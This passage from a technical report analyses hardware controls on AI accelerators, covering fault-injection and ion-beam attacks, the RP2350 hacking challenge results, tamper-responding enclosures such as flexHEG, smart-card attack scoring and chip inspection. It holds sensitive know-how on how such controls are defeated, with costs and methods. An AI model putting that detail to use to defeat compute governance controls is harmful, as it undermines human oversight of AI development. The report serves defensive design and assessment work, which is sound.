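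Breier and Hou surveyed the equipment for these attacks. Disturbing the supply voltage takes little more than wires and a power source, provided the attacker can reach the supply line. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil works through an ordinary plastic package, and a commercial pulse generator cost about $3,300 in 2022. Lasers are more precise. A typical laser setup costs around $100,000 according to the survey, although one group built a working one for under $500. The main drawback of lasers is that the attacker has to open the package and sometimes thin the silicon. A flip-chip accelerator avoids much of that work because the back of the die is bare beneath the cooler. But the chip then has to run without its usual cooling, probably at low power.

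The closest published case to an AI accelerator is an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia processor used in Tesla's driver-assistance system. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to bypass all of its boot security, the checks that let only approved software start. They warned that an implant on the board could do the same during normal operation. Such an implant would suit an owner of thousands of machines because it is cheap to copy. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says that these add-on boards, known as modchips, typically cost less than $100.

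An accelerator is probably harder to disturb this way than a Tegra, because it draws hundreds of amperes through many contacts and has capacitors close to the die that smooth out brief changes in voltage. But some faults can be caused without access to the board. Breier and Hou describe attacks that used a device's own power-management software to push the processor beyond its safe voltage and frequency. An accelerator's owner normally controls that software on every machine in the data centre, so the designer should build in voltage and frequency limits that the owner's software can't override.

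### What the RP2350 challenge tested

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024. It has dedicated defences against fault injection, including detectors for voltage glitches and a coprocessor that checks whether critical code has run in the right order. The company then offered $10,000 to the first person to recover a 128-bit secret from the chip's antifuse memory, where secure boot and a read lock protected it.

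Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The company's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip, and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company it had commissioned. In 2026 another researcher defeated a revised version of the chip. The costs in the table are from Keysight, except the last, which is from Plin (2026), *Shoot on (Core)Sight*.

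| Equipment | Protection that failed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage pulses | stored settings that disable debugging | well under $1,000 |
| Voltage pulses | secure boot | no figure |
| Home-built laser | signature check | under €1,000 |
| Electromagnetic pulses | read lock on the memory | no figure |
| Focused ion beam | secrecy of the antifuse memory | $400 to $600 an hour, for several days per chip |
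| Professional laser and infrared camera, revised chip | enforcement of the ban on debugging | about $250,000 |

The winners and Hextree described the first five attacks in a peer-reviewed paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). According to its companion document, the *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the first voltage attack and the home-built laser attack needed irreversible changes to the chip. The second voltage attack and the electromagnetic attack worked on an unmodified chip, which makes them more worrying for anyone who has to protect many devices.

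Hextree found that the glitch detectors caught many voltage pulses but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. Electromagnetic and laser faults are so localised that they could avoid setting off the detectors. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of producing several well-timed faults, and the cost of a laser attack. One of the voltage attacks exploited the way the chip handled a restart command. The code that received the command was hardened against faults, but the code that carried it out was written as if the command were already safe.

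Raspberry Pi corrected three of the flaws with a revision called A4, described in its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. Plin then recovered a test secret from an A4 chip by using laser pulses to change an ordinary register that can override the permanent ban on debugging while the chip runs. The permanent setting is protected by eight stored copies, and Plin left it untouched. A security block would have the same weakness if its coded signals ended in one unprotected decision.

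On Plin's chip, laser pulses cleared the register's bits to 0 over a much wider area than they set them to 1. On the Cambridge test chip, disturbed registers settled at 1. A designer therefore can't assume that faults will push a stored value in the safe direction.

Plin tested a single chip and located its sensitive spots by running custom software on it before locking it. An attacker who had only locked chips would need to find the spots on another sample and hope they matched.

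The challenge provides decent evidence that fault injection gets past well-intentioned defences, but little evidence about rewiring an accelerator. The ion-beam attack most resembles circuit editing, but IOActive's team used it only to read memory cells. They didn't have to change a connection, and the chip didn't have to work afterwards. They also got only a combined value for each pair of neighbouring cells. Raspberry Pi thought circuit editing might let an attacker separate the pairs, but IOActive had not demonstrated this.

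The cost of reading the memory also depends on whether the chips share a secret. At Keysight's hourly rate, reading one chip costs $9,600 to $14,400 if "several days" means three eight-hour days. That is cheap for a secret shared by an entire product line. If every chip has its own secret, reading 10,000 of them costs around $100 million or more, and the method may leave no working chips to use the secrets on.

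### Keys, buses and replaceable chips

Some proposals for governing AI accelerators depend on keys stored in the chip. These include current schemes for checking a chip's location, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Someone with physical access might extract the key and let another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by measurable differences in its hardware, and in small-scale tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. Such a fingerprint helps an inspector identify a chip, but it doesn't stop the chip from running without permission.

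An attacker can sometimes work out a key without opening the chip, by measuring its power consumption while it encrypts. Raspberry Pi ran a second contest, for attacks of this type on its hardened AES software. After almost six months there was no winner, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), so the company removed one of the defences to make the contest easier. The lack of a winner is mildly encouraging for designers who have to keep a key on the chip, though the kind of effort a public prize attracts differs from that of a state programme.

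Signals between chips are easier to reach than anything inside them. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound design and careful implementation would prevent most of them. If two chips authenticate each other and encrypt what they exchange, an attacker who taps the wires learns nothing useful, and the chips can detect any alteration. The remaining weak points are connections too simple to protect with cryptography, such as reset lines and power supplies.

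Encryption can still fail in practice. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues broke confidential computing, which should keep data secret even from the machine's owner, on Intel and AMD server processors. They used a $50 board placed between the processor and memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues attacked newer memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted the keys that such processors use to prove they are genuine, then undermined the same guarantee for Nvidia GPUs.

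These attacks used the main processor's memory modules, which plug into the board. The accelerator's own high-bandwidth memory is inside its package, where the connections are far smaller. But the GPU result shows that an accelerator's guarantees can fail because of a neighbouring chip, so an assessor has to examine every chip the permission depends on.

If a separate security chip makes the decision, an attacker can also remove it and fit another. Petrie and Aarne consider putting verification in a plug-in module that manages the server, partly because operators can replace it without changing the whole board, but the owner can replace it just as easily. Authentication stops a simple substitute, as long as the accelerator won't run without the genuine chip. The accelerator's own die has to enforce this, so the designer still has to protect that die. And if the attacker extracts the genuine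 chip's key, the substitute will pass authentication.

### Which routes distributed blocks close

Petrie's distributed blocks protect well against most of these attacks. Each block checks licences itself, so there is no separate security chip for an attacker to replace. The blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret to read, and an intercepted licence can't be reused. The optional AES blocks are an exception because they hold secret keys.

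Fault injection remains possible. A laser aimed at one block affects only that block, so the attacker would have to repeat the work thousands of times on each chip, probably after every restart. The designer can also limit how much the attacker gains from each successful fault. Suppose a fault fills a block's allowance counter with 1s, and the block authorises a billion operations a second. A 64-bit counter would last 585 years, but a 48-bit counter would run out after a little over three days. Since Petrie's licences are meant to last for days, the shorter counter would be enough for normal use.

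A voltage disturbance is more dangerous because all the blocks share a power supply. A block that the attacker has unlocked stays unlocked until its allowance runs out, so successes from separate pulses can add up. The attacker therefore does not need a single pulse to fool all 10,000 blocks together, which is very unlikely if they respond independently. If each pulse wrongly unlocks 1 per cent of the blocks that are still locked and does nothing else, fewer than one block would remain locked on average after 917 pulses.

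The outcome changes if disturbances also lock blocks. Let $q$ be the chance that a pulse unlocks a locked block, and $r$ the chance that it locks an unlocked one. After many pulses, the fraction of blocks that are unlocked settles at

$$\frac{q}{q+r}.$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent and $r$ at 10 per cent, that is only 9 per cent of the blocks. These probabilities are invented, and no one has measured them on such a chip. They still show that resisting most pulses isn't enough. A block should also discard its allowance whenever it detects a pulse, but the designer has to balance this against the ordinary voltage drops of a busy accelerator.

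Harrison and colleagues recommend repeating important checks with random delays between them. On the RP2350, Hextree could measure the random delays from outside. Knowing the delays would help an attacker less if thousands of blocks each used their own, because a pulse timed for one block would come at the wrong moment for most others. The designer loses this advantage if all the blocks take their delays from one shared generator.

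The assessor should ask for fault tests on the finished accelerator, covering the power supply, the clock and the power-management software. Tests on a single isolated block would miss disturbances that affect all the blocks.

### Housings that detect intrusion

Most of these attacks require someone to get close to the chip or the board. A tamper-responding enclosure is a housing that detects intrusion and then erases secrets or disables the device. Its usual sensor is a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit monitors the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks or disturbs the conductor. Petrie and Aarne also describe measuring how radio waves travel inside the housing, although researchers had tested the example they give only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect light, radiation and rapid temperature changes.

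The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the machine. The designer must decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the accelerator keeps working unprotected, an attacker only has to wait, but if it locks, a flat battery can put an expensive accelerator out of use.

A designer can avoid the battery by deriving a key from the electrical properties of the wall, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

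The best-established benchmark is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. At level 4, the highest, a device must detect penetration from any direction and erase its secrets immediately. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM product. The manufacturers publish little about how their protection works, so outsiders may not have studied it thoroughly.

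These products protect small cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat than an accelerator. The products are also designed to erase keys, and an accelerator may still compute after its keys are erased. The rating therefore shows that strong enclosures exist, but a manufacturer can't simply put an accelerator inside one and claim the same level of protection.

For some agreements, tamper evidence is enough. Seals and cameras adapted from nuclear material monitoring could provide it without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. An expert may be able to defeat one seal, but opening a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing would be much harder. Any tamper evidence requires the owner to let inspectors in.

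### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed proposal for enclosing AI accelerators is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose putting each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-responding enclosure with a separate secure processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could check workloads against agreed rules and block any that broke them. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

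The rules would be software, which the parties to an agreement could update if a set number of them signed the change. The processor could also block the accelerator if updates did not arrive at regular intervals, such as every three months. The report suggests letting owners go back to a permanent minimum set of rules, to prevent updates from being used to impose ever stricter ones. It also describes work on a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

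The aim in 2024 was to withstand tampering even by states, though Petrie and colleagues were unsure how much security was achievable. In a later, more cautious report, Petrie and Aarne say they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost is what an assessor most needs to know. An enclosure that takes a specialist a month to open protects a fleet of 10,000 accelerators fairly well, unless the specialist can find a method that takes an afternoon.

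### Heat and high-speed links

Nvidia's B200, a current accelerator, produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. The enclosure can pass between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. It can instead surround both, but the heat must then escape through the enclosure's wall.

Air cooling makes an enclosure difficult. Removing 1,200 watts of heat with air that warms by 20 °C takes about 50 litres of air per second. Through an opening ten centimetres square, the air would have to move at 5 metres per second. An opening that size would also give an attacker plenty of room for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling it with metal foam that blocks any straight path and monitoring the foam by radio, but the foam would also resist the airflow.

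Liquid cooling is much easier to enclose. If water warms by 10 °C, less than two litres a minute will carry the same heat, and a pipe with a 6-millimetre bore is wide enough. The liquid could also stay inside the enclosure in a closed loop and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside. The densest new accelerator racks already use liquid cooling, so enclosure is becoming more manageable, at least for new equipment.

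The data connections are harder to avoid. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes per second with the rest of the server. Any cable that crosses the wall creates a gap in the sensors, and an attacker can tap the cable outside the enclosure. Unless the secure processor encrypts the traffic, the owner can read and alter it.

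| Traffic to encrypt on an H100 | Estimated share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|
| Links to the rest of the server | 0.5% |
| Links to neighbouring accelerators | 3% |
| Links to its own memory | 11% |

These are rough estimates by Petrie and Aarne, who assume that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. Dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient. Even so, the estimates are a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. They also make it attractive to enclose several accelerators together, because the traffic between them then needs no encryption.

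A larger enclosure causes other problems. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators. Assuming 5 per cent fail each year, a sealed rack would lose about ten in three years, and nobody could replace them without breaking the seal. The owner would have to buy spares in advance. An attacker who defeated the enclosure would also get access to all 72 at once.

Cost also limits the design. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would typically tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent cost increase, perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, 1 to 2 per cent is only $300 to $600, which has to cover the verifier, sensors, battery and housing.

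### On the accelerator's die or beside it

Some designs, such as Petrie's off-switch, put the verification circuits on the same die as the accelerator. Others, such as the main flexHEG design, use a separate verifier and rely on an enclosure to keep the two together. Petrie helped write both proposals, so the two approaches don't come from separate groups of researchers. The choice depends on whom the parties distrust and how soon they need the protection.

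Putting the verifier on the accelerator's die mainly makes tampering harder for the owner, who can't unplug a circuit that is part of the accelerator and would need something like a focused ion beam (FIB) to alter a signal that never leaves the die. According to Petrie and Aarne, it also makes the supply chain safer, because nobody can divert accelerators before a factory adds the verifier.

The case for a separate verifier is stronger when the parties distrust the chip maker. Two rival governments may both refuse to rely on secret circuits designed by one company in one of their countries. A small separate processor can have a published design, and inspectors can compare sample chips with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three verifiers from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. A separate verifier can also check what the accelerator is computing without the maker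 having to reveal how the accelerator works, whereas Petrie's blocks check only whether a licence is valid.

A separate verifier could also be in use sooner, because an enclosure with one might fit accelerators that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding circuits to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Older chips would therefore remain useful until 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start. The network card is one candidate for the separate verifier, since it already handles the traffic between servers and some operators already replace it with their own.

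The separate verifier's security depends almost entirely on the enclosure. An attacker who gets inside without setting off the response may only need to rewire a circuit board to bypass the verifier. With on-die blocks, the attacker would still have to edit them one by one or disturb them all at once.

The enclosure and the security blocks complement each other. The enclosure keeps coils, lasers and probes away from the die, which protects the blocks against fault attacks that adding more blocks doesn't prevent. It also keeps an attacker from taking a bare chip straight to a FIB. If the enclosure fails, the attacker still has to do expensive editing that a separate verifier would have let them avoid. For attacks that require both opening the enclosure and editing the chip, the survival rates multiply. If 80 per cent of accelerators survive the opening and 37 per cent of those survive the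 edits, the attacker ends up with about 30 per cent of the original number.

A designer could also make the two parts depend on each other. The separate verifier would check the workload and issue short-lived licences, and the blocks on the die would stop the accelerator when the licences stopped. Removing the verifier would therefore not help an attacker. However, the verifier would need a private key to sign the licences, so the design would again contain a secret that an attacker could steal. Each verifier should therefore have its own key, which only one accelerator accepts.

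Some attacks can still get through the enclosure, because power and the owner's commands to the power-management software have to come from outside. The voltage regulators and their monitors should therefore be inside, with limits that no outside command can change. It is safer for the enclosure's alarm to send the die a regular signed message that everything is in order than to send a "stop" signal, because cutting the link then stops the messages and locks the blocks.

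## Rating the difficulty and testing the claim

For decades, smart-card makers have had to show that their chips are hard to break, using a points system from the Common Criteria. Under this international standard, an independent laboratory attacks a product and a certification body reviews the result. The European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), lists version 2 as applicable, with a final file dated 16 December 2025. The points below come from the February 2025 text of version 2, which the European Commission had not yet adopted, so anyone preparing a formal rating should check the final file. The scheme is in regular use, as shown by the German security agency BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-0013* (2026).

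### How a laboratory scores an attack

The laboratory divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, someone works out the attack, shows that it succeeds and writes instructions. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows those instructions on another chip. The laboratory assigns points for what each phase requires and adds them up.

| Factor | Levels | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
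|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over one month / four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8 / 10 |
| Expertise | layman / proficient / expert / several kinds of expert | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / automatic top rating |
| Chips needed | under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
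| Equipment | none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test samples | public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | not allowed |

Equipment that costs more than €200,000 normally counts as bespoke, and equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised. A high-end focused ion beam (FIB) machine is bespoke and a low-end one is specialised, and operating either usually counts as expert work. "Critical" knowledge is information the maker restricts to teams with a strict need to know. Special samples are chips on which the maker has turned off some protections or revealed a secret to save time for the laboratory.

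The total for the easiest attack gives the rating, which names the strongest class of attacker that the chip resists.

| Rating | Points needed |
|---|---|
| High | at least 31 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| None | 15 or fewer |

Certificates show the two highest ratings as AVA_VAN.4 for moderate and AVA_VAN.5 for high, according to the draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (iTeh Standards, 2026).

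The exploitation phase adds no points if the attacker has already extracted a master key that every chip shares. A shared secret therefore lowers a design's score by many points, which is fitting because extracting the key from one accelerator would compromise the whole fleet.

### Scoring one wire and 10,000 blocks

The next table compares two imaginary accelerators. An attacker can unlock everything on the first by forcing one wire. The second has 10,000 independent security blocks, each of which needs one edit. All the inputs are assumptions, and only the points come from the official scale.

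| Assumed input | One wire | Points | 10,000 blocks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | two months | 5 | over four months | 6 |
| Time to repeat it | under a day | 3 | 417 days, at one hour per edit | 10 |
| Expertise | expert in both phases | 5 + 4 | the same | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | public | 0 | public | 0 |
| Chips needed | 10 to 29 to find it, under 10 to repeat it | 1 + 0 | the same | 1 + 0 |
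| Equipment | reverse-engineering workstation and high-end FIB to find it, FIB to repeat it | 7 + 6 | the same | 7 + 6 |
| **Total** | | **31** | | **39** |

Both chips get the top rating. Needing ten thousand times as many edits adds only eight points, and the top rating has no upper limit, so the difference doesn't affect the rating. The one-wire chip only just qualifies, and its total would fall to 29, which is Moderate, if the laboratory decided that finding the attack didn't need a separate reverse-engineering workstation.

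The claim that an accelerator "meets the highest smart-card level" may therefore describe a chip that one good edit would unlock. The assessor should ask for the total, the inputs behind it and the attack the laboratory considered easiest.

### What the score leaves out for accelerators

The points rate the difficulty of succeeding on one more chip, but an accelerator's owner may want 10,000 working ones. If only one chip in ten survives the attack, the attacker uses up ten chips per success. That earns the design two points, but an owner who attacked 10,000 accelerators would lose 9,000 of them.

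ENISA also treats an attack as "not practical", which means an automatic High rating, if repeating it takes too many chips. The limit is 500 for a product made in large numbers. That limit makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who has to collect bank cards, but an owner of 10,000 accelerators could sacrifice 500 of them to obtain a secret that unlocked the other 9,500.

The scheme also adds the two phases together as if they mattered about equally. For a fleet, a better measure is

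$$C = F + \frac{N}{Y}\,c,$$

where $F$ is the one-time cost of finding the attack, $c$ the cost of attempting it on one chip, $Y$ the fraction of chips that survive, and $N$ the number of working chips the attacker wants. When $N$ is 10,000, the repeated work nearly always dominates.

The scale's most serious gap is that it can overstate the difficulty of an attack for a state. It awards points for knowledge of the design because outsiders have trouble getting it, but the accelerator's designer or factory may be in the attacker's own country. Suppose an attacker with the layout files can find the one-wire attack in under a month without a reverse-engineering workstation. If the laboratory classes the files as critical, this route scores 33, so the official rating stays at 31. For an attacker who already has the files, the same route would score only 27, which is Moderate.

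*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that states can edit circuits but calls doing so on thousands of chips "economically implausible". That is true only if each chip needs many edits, because at one edit per chip the beam time for the whole fleet would cost only a few million dollars. The paper is more persuasive when it warns that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. The smart-card score doesn't cover such a backdoor, because it measures attacks on the chip as designed.

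### Two trusted chips that researchers broke

Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reported an attack on the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor processor that protected payment terminals and pay-TV systems. A European signals security agency had described the chip's series as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke the chip in a student laboratory in less than three months, using an ordinary computer and about $300 of parts.

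The processor kept its program encrypted in external memory and decrypted each instruction internally. Kuhn sent it more than 300 guesses at encrypted instructions a second and watched how it reacted. At that speed, trying all 65,536 combinations of two bytes takes less than four minutes. He learned enough to make the processor output the contents of its memory. One version of the chip had an extra metal layer to stop probing, but Kuhn did not touch the silicon in this attack.

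On today's scale, finding this attack would score about 11 points, for an expert working more than a month with standard equipment, and repeating it would score between 4 and 7. The total of 15 to 18 would give the processor either no rating or a Basic one. Anderson and Kuhn mention no formal certificate, so the case shows the weakness of reputation more than of certification. It still matters for certification, because a laboratory can score only the attacks it thinks of, and this one had clearly not occurred to the processor's designers or evaluators. An accelerator with a flawless layer of security blocks could fail the same way if its testers examined only the blocks.

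Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon security chip, which he presented in February 2010, is closer to the ion-beam work considered here. Chips in this family stored encryption keys in PCs and were also used in products such as Microsoft's Xbox 360. Tarnovsky's *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010) describes chips of this class as having features under 220 nanometres and at least four metal layers. Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) gives the fullest account of the attack. He used a FIB to bridge the wires of the protective mesh, which let him open holes 3 micrometres wide without triggering it. He could then read unencrypted data inside the processor.

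Redmondmag reports that the project took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, after which Tarnovsky could get into another chip in six or seven hours. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports that it took about nine months and that microscope time cost $350 an hour. Tarnovsky told Wilson that most of the time had gone into learning how to do it.

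Infineon had submitted the chip to independent testing. In CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, the company said it had known such an attack was possible, and that the tests had found it required so much skill that few users were at risk. The security certificate database sec-certs lists a 2007 German certificate for an Infineon product at AVA_VLA.4, the highest vulnerability level in the older version of the Common Criteria. But the press reports don't identify the certificate for the chip Tarnovsky broke, so it isn't certain that the chip was certified at that level.

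His attack would score 30 to 33 points on the current scale, assuming he used more than 30 chips to develop it and fewer than ten for each later success, so the testers' judgement of its difficulty looks about right. One skilled person with rented equipment managed it within a year, so people who took "high" to mean "out of reach" were mistaken. Ratings also go out of date. If an attacker can now buy a good enough FIB for less than €200,000, the equipment rating drops to "specialised" and the total to about 26.

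An Infineon executive also played down the risk because "you are just attacking one computer". That is reasonable for a lost laptop, but someone who owns 10,000 chips may want to alter them all. At six and a half hours per chip and $350 an hour, that would cost about $23 million if every chip survives, and the original research is less than 1 per cent of the total. The $1 billion project that Petrie's off-switch is meant to resist could afford this. The time per chip therefore matters more than the months of research, although an accelerator made on a newer process would be harder to edit.

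### What a credible test would include

A test of a distributed design should start by giving an independent team the complete layout. Otherwise, the team would spend most of its budget reconstructing something a state may already have. According to ENISA, smart-card laboratories spend about three person-months testing a new chip, half the time Tarnovsky needed for a device much simpler than an accelerator.

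Some evidence suggests that access to the design helps people find flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports Intel's statement that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. However, a company's staff may have little reason to publicise a flaw that would delay a product. Anderson and Kuhn point to the nuclear weapons community, where competing laboratories or agencies try to defeat each other's protections. A rival chip company would have the skills and motives to do this, but the designer would be reluctant to show it the layout.

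The team should look for points that the blocks share before it edits anything, since finding one could make the number of blocks irrelevant. Anderson and Kuhn describe an example from early pay-TV cards. Broadcasters switched off unpaid channels by sending a signal that made the card change its memory. Changing the memory required a high voltage from a separate contact, so subscribers covered the contact with tape, and the card could no longer record that they had lost access. Licence-counting blocks that depend on a shared high voltage could have the same flaw.

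The search also has to extend beyond the die. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who can't alter a chip may find a weakness in its connections that lets them take the assembly apart and put it back together. They recommend examining subsystems in combination as well as separately. For an accelerator, these subsystems include the memory, the interposer, the power regulators and the software that controls them.

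After that, the team should edit real chips made on the same process as the product. With Petrie's blocks, the manufacturer can make this easier by issuing valid licences to every block except the one under attack. If the edit works, the whole chip runs, so the testers can tell whether each edit succeeded without defeating the other 9,999 blocks. They should also edit neighbouring blocks on the same chip to see whether damage accumulates.

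The number of attempts determines what the results can support. If the team makes 300 edits without ruining a chip, the true rate of fatal damage could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who needs 1,000 edits per chip might then succeed on every chip or on almost none. Frequent damage is easier to interpret. If 5 edits out of 100 are fatal, the true rate is probably at least 1.6 per cent. Even at 1.6 per cent, only about one chip in 15 million would still work after 1,000 edits.

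Both calculations assume that failures are independent and that the team doesn't improve with practice. The published results should therefore give the rate for the last edits separately from the first, along with:

- the time per edit, including preparation;
- harmless failures and fatal ones as separate figures;
- the layer and wire pitch of each target;
- how long the edited chips ran at full load.

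Three hundred edits at an hour each would cost $30,000 to $105,000 in beam time at the university rental prices quoted earlier. Even if preparation costs several times as much, the total would be small compared with the cost of developing an accelerator.

Checking the designer's estimates also requires real silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget once the designer adds glitch detectors and protection against eavesdropping on power use. This objection only partly applies to Petrie's main block, which needs glitch detectors but has no secret key to protect. If finished blocks are much larger than estimated, the designer may use fewer of them, which would reduce the number of edits an attacker needs.

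The test is best run before the accelerator's design is final, on a small chip with a few dozen blocks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that when the same chip runs and verifies AI work, tightening its security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. A company that discovers a common point just before launch will be under great pressure to ship anyway.

### Checking what the factory made

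Even a sound design protects nothing if the factory makes something else. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the manufactured chips. If a fraction $q$ of the chips contain a malicious change, and imaging reveals the change in an altered chip with probability $r$, the chance that a random sample of $k$ chips misses it is

$$P_{\text{missed}} = (1 - qr)^k .$$

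If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and imaging always reveals the change, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per accelerator, testing that sample destroys $9 million of hardware. If imaging catches only half of the altered chips, the sample has to double. A change to the masks is much easier to catch because it appears in every chip, so a few careful teardowns may be enough.

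The value of $r$ is the weak point, but inspectors can measure it by secretly adding altered chips to the sample. Some changes are hard to see. Anderson and Kuhn had heard of components that looked like transistors but were only connections, and of gates that ignored one of their inputs. They said that a Cambridge laboratory's techniques could reveal these. The laboratory had needed two weeks and about six chips to reverse-engineer Intel's 80386 processor, which has 275,000 transistors. An H100 has almost 300,000 times as many, so inspectors would have to compare images with the layout files automatically, or concentrate on the security blocks and their shared wiring.

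The inspectors should choose the chips themselves, after delivery, so that the factory can't prepare clean ones. They also need layout files they know are genuine, because comparing a chip with its files won't reveal a backdoor that is in both. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single check gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and neutral third parties to carry them out. Rival governments would probably insist on neutral inspectors anyway.

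### Preventing tampering or making it detectable

Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use, even by people who never allow the chips to be inspected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that prevention is the wrong standard against a state and proposes tamper evidence instead, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material. On this view, the protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces.

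Anderson and Kuhn reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from military practice. The only packages they knew of that were meant to withstand a well-funded organisation with unsupervised access were the sensors used to verify arms treaties. One type sat in a steel tube surrounded by concrete, so solid that its own seismometers would probably detect any tampering, and inspectors could also arrive unannounced. Preventing the loss of a secret with near certainty was far harder, and they thought it required both explosives and guards. A senior official told them that protection can only "impose cost and delay" against a capable opponent.

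Invasive attacks tend to leave evidence or destroy the device, according to *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a set of workshop slides from Cambridge. An ion-beam edit leaves a hole or a patch of foreign metal, though an inspector may have to remove the cooler or section the chip to find it. A brief voltage fault may leave no trace. Inspectors looking for edits can check a random sample of the fleet. If an owner has altered one accelerator in ten, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. The inspectors must also be able to recognise it, which needs testing with the same kind of blind trial as the factory checks.

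Petrie and Aarne distinguish secret cheating from open cheating. Tamper evidence deters an owner who wants to hide a violation, and Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verifying what accelerators have already done. It doesn't stop an owner who is willing to expel the inspectors and break the agreement openly. Enforcing a promise about future use therefore requires protection that disables the accelerator before the attacker can remove the controls.

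Smuggled or stolen accelerators also need protection that prevents tampering, because inspectors don't know where they are. For declared data centres under an agreement with inspections, detection is the more realistic goal, if governments learn of a violation early enough to respond. The number of edits per chip determines how much time governments have. At an hour per edit, ten machines could convert 10,000 accelerators in six weeks if each needed one edit, but would take more than eleven years if each needed 100.
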